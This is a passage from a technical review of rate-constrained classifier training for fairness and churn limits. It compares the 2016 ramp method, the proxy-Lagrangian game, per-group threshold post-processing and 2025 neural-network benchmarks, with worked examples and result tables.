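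Fixing the threshold can reduce both churn and errors. Suppose the deployed model labels an example positive and the new one does so with probability 0.9. The randomized classifier adds 0.1 to the expected churn, while the fixed one always labels the example positive and adds nothing. Now suppose that 80% of the examples labeled positive with probability 0.8 are truly positive. A fixed classifier labels them all positive and is wrong 20% of the time. A randomized one is wrong 32% of the time, because it also labels some of the true positives negative.

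The fixed classifier isn't guaranteed to meet the constraints in general, but its churn on the training data is at most double the target, because it changes a decision only if the randomized version would do so at least half the time. The same reasoning gives no useful bound for the 80% rule, 0.8 × pos(A) + neg(B) ≤ 1, because doubling the limit gives 2 and the left side can never exceed 1.8.

Cotter and colleagues later examined a different kind of randomized classifier, which picks one of several trained models for each prediction. In seven experiments with their preferred training method, the best single model was never worse than the mixture on both test error and constraint violation, though it was sometimes better on one and worse on the other. On a task of matching business listings, the single model had an error of 17.0% and missed its worst constraint by 17.1 percentage points,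 compared with 19.8% and 9.0 points for the mixture. Cotter and colleagues add that randomized classifiers take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may feel less fair to the people they classify.

### What the guarantee says about new data

An appendix to the 2016 paper gives a limit on how far rates can rise on new data. Theorem 1 applies to the randomized classifier, under a cap on the Lagrange multipliers, and assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, no rate on new data exceeds the ramp rate on its training dataset, which has nᵢ examples, by more than E/√nᵢ, where

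E = 1 + (4X²/λ) × S + √(8 ln(4k/δ))

X is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors, and k is the number of datasets. S is the sum of the weights on the rates in the objective and the constraints, with the constraint weights multiplied by the cap.

With a fixed λ, the margin shrinks as the datasets grow, which is what one would hope for. But the Adult experiment set λ to 1/n, with n = 32,561. The features are zeros and ones, so X is at least 1, and the weights for the error rate alone bring S to at least 1. Even for a dataset of all n examples, the middle term contributes at least

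4n/√n = 4√n ≈ 720

A rate lies between 0 and 1, so a bound that lets it rise by up to 720 rules nothing out. The actual term is about 10,000, because about 14 features equal 1 for each person, which makes X² about 14. With λ = 1/n, the bound also gets looser as the amount of data grows. Reducing the term to 0.05 with X and S both equal to 1 would require a λ of about 0.44, some 14,000 times the value used.

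The constraints may still hold on new data, and on Adult the test ratios followed κ fairly closely. The evidence for this comes from the test set, not the theorem.

A held-out test gives a developer much more usable information. The Adult test set contains 5,421 women, and for a classifier chosen without looking at them, Hoeffding's inequality puts their measured positive rate within 1.8 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. That margin is still wide enough to matter for a legal ratio such as the 80% rule. If the measured rates are 25% for men and 20% for women, the classifier just passes, but if the women's true rate is 18.2%, the ratio is about 73%.

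Small groups make both training and checking harder. In a later Adult experiment, Cotter and colleagues required recall in each of four groups to be at least 95% of overall recall. Their preferred randomized classifier reduced the worst violation on the training data from 8.0 points to 1.8, but on the test data the violation was 5.6 points, the same as without constraints. One difficulty was that the training data contained only 345 Black people with positive labels, and the test data 179. If true recall is 60%, an estimate from 179 people has a standard error of 3.7 points. The researchers advise practitioners to "plan to overfit the constraints" by setting stricter limits than the goal requires.

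### Setting the multipliers on separate data

In the 2016 method, the same examples determine both the feature weights and the multipliers. If the classifier meets a constraint only by overfitting, the multiplier does not rise. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting the training data in half, fitting the model on one half and measuring the constraints on the other. If recall falls short on the second half, its multiplier rises, which increases the penalty for missed positives in the first half.

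The second half influences the model only through a few multipliers, so the new guarantee depends on the number of constraints and not on the number of model weights. For m constraints and nᵥ examples in the second half, the gap between measured and true violations is at most

B × √[(m ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2nᵥ)]

where B and B′ reflect how much one example can contribute and ε is the optimization tolerance. With four constraints, half of the Adult training data, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and both constants equal to 1, this comes to about 0.03. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, each member counts about ten times as much and the bound exceeds 0.3, so it is still weak for small groups. It also assumes an idealized optimizer, and the experiments used simpler algorithms without the guarantee.

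The table gives test results for one of these algorithms, averaged over 100 random splits. The violation is the largest amount, in percentage points, by which the classifier missed any constraint. A negative figure means it did better than every constraint required.

| Dataset | Error, no constraints | Violation | Error, same data | Violation | Error, separate data | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
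| Communities and Crime | 14.2% | 30.0 | 17.3% | 2.2 | 19.9% | −0.8 |
| Business listings | 15.6% | 27.8 | 22.2% | 7.3 | 22.1% | 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 7.5 | 15.6% | 1.1 | 16.9% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 4.6 | 35.3% | 3.8 | 37.8% | 0.4 |

Separate data clearly improved constraint satisfaction on three of the four datasets. The exception was business listings, where the constraints included 95% recall in each of 16 countries. The classifier missed its limits there by 4.0 points even on the half of the data used to set the multipliers, so poor generalization was only part of the problem.

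On the other three datasets, the improvement raised error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Much of this increase probably came from fitting the model to half as many examples. On Adult and COMPAS, the models trained this way had lower training error but higher test error than those that used all the data, a typical sign of overfitting. Cotter and colleagues chose needlessly complex neural networks for these two datasets to make overfitting visible, so a simpler model might gain less from the split.

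Ordinary constraints had already removed most of the violation on Adult without increasing test error. The rule there was somewhat looser than in 2016, since it compared each group's positive rate with 80% of the overall rate rather than 80% of the highest group's rate. To remove the remaining violation of 1.1 points, a developer might do better to use all the data for fitting and require a ratio of 82% or 83% when the goal is 80%. The paper does not compare splitting the data with this simpler remedy.

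## Choosing between this method, its successors and simpler alternatives

Cotter and colleagues found the 2016 solver too slow and limited, and replaced it within two years. They kept the constraints but changed how training enforces them. A developer can now use the newer method, or train an ordinary model and adjust its decision thresholds afterwards. Adjusting thresholds is simpler, and the evidence favours it for some fairness goals.

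### The proxy-Lagrangian

The successor, *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018), starts from the 2016 solver's penalized objective, the Lagrangian, and treats training as a game. One player adjusts the model to lower this objective, and the other adjusts the multipliers to raise it. The first player needs the slope of each constraint, but the slope of a prediction rate is zero almost everywhere, so this player needs a smooth approximation of the rate. The second player needs only the size of each violation, which can be computed exactly by counting predictions.

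Let θ be the model's parameters, g₀(θ) the training objective, and gᵢ(θ) the amount by which the true rates exceed limit i. Let hᵢ(θ) be a smoother upper bound on gᵢ(θ), usually built from hinge functions. The two players then work on different functions:

model: minimize v₀ g₀(θ) + Σᵢ vᵢ hᵢ(θ)

multipliers: maximize Σᵢ vᵢ gᵢ(θ)

The weights v are non-negative and add up to 1. At each step the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the first function. It then counts the model's predictions, raises the weights of the violated constraints and rescales all the weights. It periodically saves a copy of the model.

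The four-example classifier from the discussion of the hinge labels half of its examples positive, but its hinge average is 0.90. Under a coverage limit of 55%, an algorithm that used the hinge for both players would keep raising the multiplier, although the classifier already complies. With the true count, the multiplier would fall. The 2016 method used the ramp for both players, so it controlled the ramp rate, which can differ from a fixed classifier's true rate.

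### Why the solution may be a mixture of models

With neural networks, there may be no single model for training to settle on. Suppose training can reach only three classifiers:

| Classifier | Error | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 4 points |
| Q | 16% | −2 points |
| R | 15% | 0 |

Of P, Q and R, R is the best one that satisfies the constraint. With an ordinary Lagrangian and a multiplier v, the penalized objectives are 0.10 + 0.04v for P, 0.16 − 0.02v for Q and 0.15 for R. P has the lowest value when v is below 1, and Q when v is above 1. They tie at 0.14 when v = 1, which is still below 0.15, so R does not minimize the objective for any v. P's violation raises v until training switches to Q, whose slack lowers v again. Cotter and colleagues saw error and violations oscillate in this way when they trained a small neural network on COMPAS.

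A randomized classifier that uses P for a third of its predictions and Q for the rest meets the limit exactly on average. Its error is 14%, lower than R's. After training, the algorithm looks for the best such mixture of the saved models by solving a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables. With m constraints, the best mixture never needs more than m + 1 models. In an experiment with four constraints, the program kept three of 100 saved models.

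The guarantees are weaker than they first appear. For neural networks, the proof assumes an "oracle" that finds a nearly optimal model for any fixed multipliers. This assumption appears in the abstract of the 2019 journal version of Cotter and colleagues' paper, but not in the 2018 abstract. In practice the researchers use stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps on random batches and isn't guaranteed to find such a model. The proof also compares the result only with models that satisfy the smooth stand-ins, so it doesn't show that the method is more accurate than one that uses the hinge throughout. Any advantage has to be shown in experiments.

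### Mixed results on Adult

Two experiments on the Adult income data used linear classifiers and the same goal. Recall for women, men, Black people and white people each had to reach at least 95% of overall recall. The first experiment, in the two-player paper by Cotter and colleagues, clearly favoured the proxy-Lagrangian. These are its test results, with each group's recall as a percentage of overall recall:

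| Training | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Men and white people met the target in every case. The hinge version overshot it for the other two groups and raised the error by 1.3 points. The proxy-Lagrangian came within a point of the target without reducing accuracy.

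The second experiment, from the longer 2018 preprint by Cotter and colleagues, used a different data split and compared more variants. The violation is measured in percentage points for the worst group, so a negative figure means that every group did better than its target.

| Training | Final classifier | Test error | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Single model | 14.3% | 5.6 |
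| Hinge for both players | Mixture | 14.4% | 0.3 |
| Hinge for both players | Best single model | 14.5% | −3.2 |
| Proxy, update with guarantees | Mixture | 14.3% | 5.6 |
| Proxy, update with guarantees | Best single model | 14.4% | 1.5 |
| Proxy, simpler update | Mixture | 14.3% | 0.6 |
| Proxy, simpler update | Best single model | 14.3% | −0.2 |

Using the hinge did almost no harm this time. The theoretically recommended mixture did no better on the test data than an unconstrained model, and the best result came from a variant with no guarantees. The exact ranking means little, because the test set had so few Black people with positive labels.

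The two proxy variants differ in how they update the multipliers. The proof requires a complicated rule that limits "swap regret", meaning the improvement possible from consistently replacing one choice of multipliers with another. The simpler rule compares the multipliers only with the best fixed choice. Across seven datasets, the simpler rule usually produced slightly smaller violations and slightly higher error. On one dataset, for recognizing map searches, the complicated rule produced both smaller violations and lower error.

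Cotter and colleagues call it "inconclusive" whether the proxy-Lagrangian gives better solutions in practice, although it usually did better on the training data. They recommend either the mixture with guarantees or a simpler recipe that uses the hinge to update the model and true counts to update the multipliers, then keeps the best saved model. The simpler recipe seems the better default, because it produces one fixed classifier and the extra theory brought no consistent benefit.

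Neither version handles goals that are not weighted sums of rates, such as equal precision across groups. A talk abstract on SlidesLive (2019) describes an extension that adds a third player for such goals.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

The 2016 fairness experiment had no comparison with post-processing, which sets a separate threshold for each group after ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested it against a range of other methods. (Moritz Hardt was one of the researchers who proposed post-processing.)

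Their five main tasks used data from a US census survey, covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and divided them into four groups by race. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Further tests, including two-group versions of the tasks and a medical survey, brought the total to 11,000 models.

Two of the fairness methods came from Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 "reductions" approach, which is closely related to the proxy-Lagrangian. It turns constrained training into a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted examples. One version adjusts the multipliers from round to round and returns a mixture of models. The other tries a grid of multipliers and returns a single model, but searching the grid becomes impractical as the number of constraints grows.

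Cruz and Hardt measured violations of equalized odds by the largest gap between any two groups in recall or false positive rate. Methods are hard to compare on this measure because they can also differ in accuracy. If one model has 80% accuracy and a gap of 20 points, and another has 78% and a gap of 5, neither is clearly better. One model may also have started from a better learning algorithm than the other.

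Their solution was "unprocessing". They kept each model's scores, discarded its thresholds and chose new ones for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This showed how informative the scores were. They picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, then reset its thresholds under a series of limits on the gap between groups. Eliminating the gap entirely can require random decisions for some groups, but in one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points made these unnecessary.

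On every task, this one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. It also trained much faster than the reductions method that returns a mixture, which took about ten times as long as the gradient-boosted trees it was built on.

Fairness methods can still be useful. On three of the five main tasks, the model with the best scores was one Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method. They suggest that the extra computation may explain this. They advise finding the best scores, whichever method produces them, and then setting the thresholds.

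The study covers only tabular data and equalized odds, and it did not test the 2016 method or the proxy-Lagrangian. Group thresholds also require knowing each person's group at decision time and being allowed to use it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out group thresholds in employment selection, where the 80% rule comes from. A constrained classifier with sex among its features may face the same objection, but constrained training can also leave group membership out of the features and use it only to measure the rates during training.

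### Where thresholds fall short

Post-processing can only use the information in the scores. In 2017 Blake Woodworth and colleagues gave examples in which it is far from optimal, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge them. In an invented example of how this can happen, groups A and B have 100 people each, with 90 positive labels in A and 10 in B. A single feature matches the label for 80% of people, regardless of group or label. Of the 26 people in A whose feature indicates a negative label, 18 are still positive. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the feature, labels everyone in A positive and everyone in B negative, and is wrong 10% of the time.

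A support vector machine with little regularization learns this rule and gives everyone in a group the same score, so no threshold can separate the group's members. Equalized odds then requires that everyone have the same chance of a yes, which gives an error of 50%. A classifier trained under the constraint could instead predict from the feature, with an error of 20%.

A model that estimates probabilities avoids the problem. Its scores are 97% or 69% in group A, depending on the feature, and 31% or 3% in group B. With thresholds of 80% for A and 20% for B, its predictions match the feature, and the error is again 20%. Consistent with this result, Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that post-processing is close to optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt think that gradient boosting gets close enough on tabular data. The 2016 paper's baseline was a support vector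 machine, so post-processing its scores would have been a weaker test than post-processing a probability model.

Some goals involve groups that a developer can't identify at decision time. In one Google task, Cotter and colleagues had about 71,000 training examples with unreliable labels and 1,814 carefully labeled ones that represented known problems. They wanted an error of at most 33% on the careful set. Ordinary training gave an error of 36% on that set and 35.4% on the noisy test data. Training on the careful set alone raised the noisy test error to 39.3%. The simpler proxy recipe met the 33% limit with a noisy test error of 35.2%. The careful examples were also used in training, so the error on new problem cases might be higher. But thresholds are not an obvious alternative, because a developer can't tell whether a new example belongs with the careful set.

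The choice is less clear for churn. In principle, a developer could limit churn by setting thresholds according to the old model's decision, for example requiring a probability of at least 60% to overturn a no and below 40% to overturn a yes. But the old model would have to keep running alongside the new one.

Constrained training builds the limit into the new model. In another Google task, the deployed model had an error of 39.7%, and the researchers wanted a replacement that lost no more than 5% of the deployed model's correct decisions in any of ten regions. An unconstrained replacement cut the error to 27.6% but exceeded the limit by 32 points in the worst region. The simpler proxy recipe cut the error to 31.9% and exceeded the limit by 1.4 points. Compared with the unconstrained replacement, it gave up about a third of the improvement in error and removed nearly all of the excess over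 the limit.

### Constrained training of neural networks since 2025

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent algorithms in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* and found none with theoretical guarantees for the general case, in which the objective and constraints are neither convex nor smooth and both are estimated from samples.

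They then compared four practical algorithms on income data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people, instead of the difference in rates, because rates don't change smoothly enough for gradient methods. The table gives average test results over ten runs. The gap is the difference between the two groups' positive prediction rates, which is twice the paper's "independence" measure.

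| Training | Gap in positive rates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 19.6 points | 20.9% |
| Fairness penalty | 18.2 points | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 11.6 points | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 16.6 points | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 17.2 points | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 20.6 points | 21.2% |

Kliachkin and colleagues judge the two Lagrangian methods the best compromise, but most of the gaps are still large, which is unsurprising when the constraint applies to a different quantity. A developer who cares about prediction rates should constrain those rates. In a second test, with five groups defined by marital status, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constraints but was more sensitive to its settings.

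Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, require rates to be equal instead of within a tolerance. The multiplier for an equality constraint can be negative, so it can push a group's rate up or down. On COMPAS, the equality constraint gave as small a gap between groups as a tolerance of 0.01 points, while a tolerance of 1 point left a noticeably larger gap.

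The same method can also fix the positive rate at a chosen value. Requiring a rate of 50% in every group gave the same test accuracy as requiring only equal rates across groups, but requiring 10% or 90% produced classifiers that gave almost every example the same label. Barthakur and Chamon also prove a bound on how well such solutions generalize to new data. The bound assumes continuous functions, so it applies to the sigmoids that replaced the counts in their experiments but not to the counts.

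For many teams, the choice may depend on the available software. Google's code for the proxy-Lagrangian began in TensorFlow's "contrib" folder, which TensorFlow 2 dropped. In 2020, Google promoted a separate library, TensorFlow Constrained Optimization. Kliachkin and colleagues do not include that library among the main toolboxes in their 2025 review. They name Cooper, a newer library for Lagrangian methods, as the closest to their own work. Before choosing Google's library, it is worth checking that it runs with a current version of TensorFlow.

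### Which approach to try first

| Situation | Starting point |
|---|---|
| One limit on overall coverage or recall | An ordinary model with one adjusted threshold |
| Equal error rates on tabular data, with group membership known and usable for each decision | The most accurate probability model, with a threshold for each group |
| Group membership available only in the training data | Training with rate constraints |
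| Several goals on different datasets, such as low churn and minimum recall in each country | Training with rate constraints, using true counts for the multipliers |
| A ratio such as equal precision across groups | A method for non-linear functions of rates |

The 2016 solver still suits the narrow case of a linear model with a few constraints and a starting classifier that already satisfies them. Each round then keeps the ramp rates within their limits, which the proxy-Lagrangian method does not guarantee for its individual steps. Even in this case, training a probability model and adjusting its thresholds first is worthwhile, because it takes little work and gives a baseline for judging whether the constrained classifier is any better.
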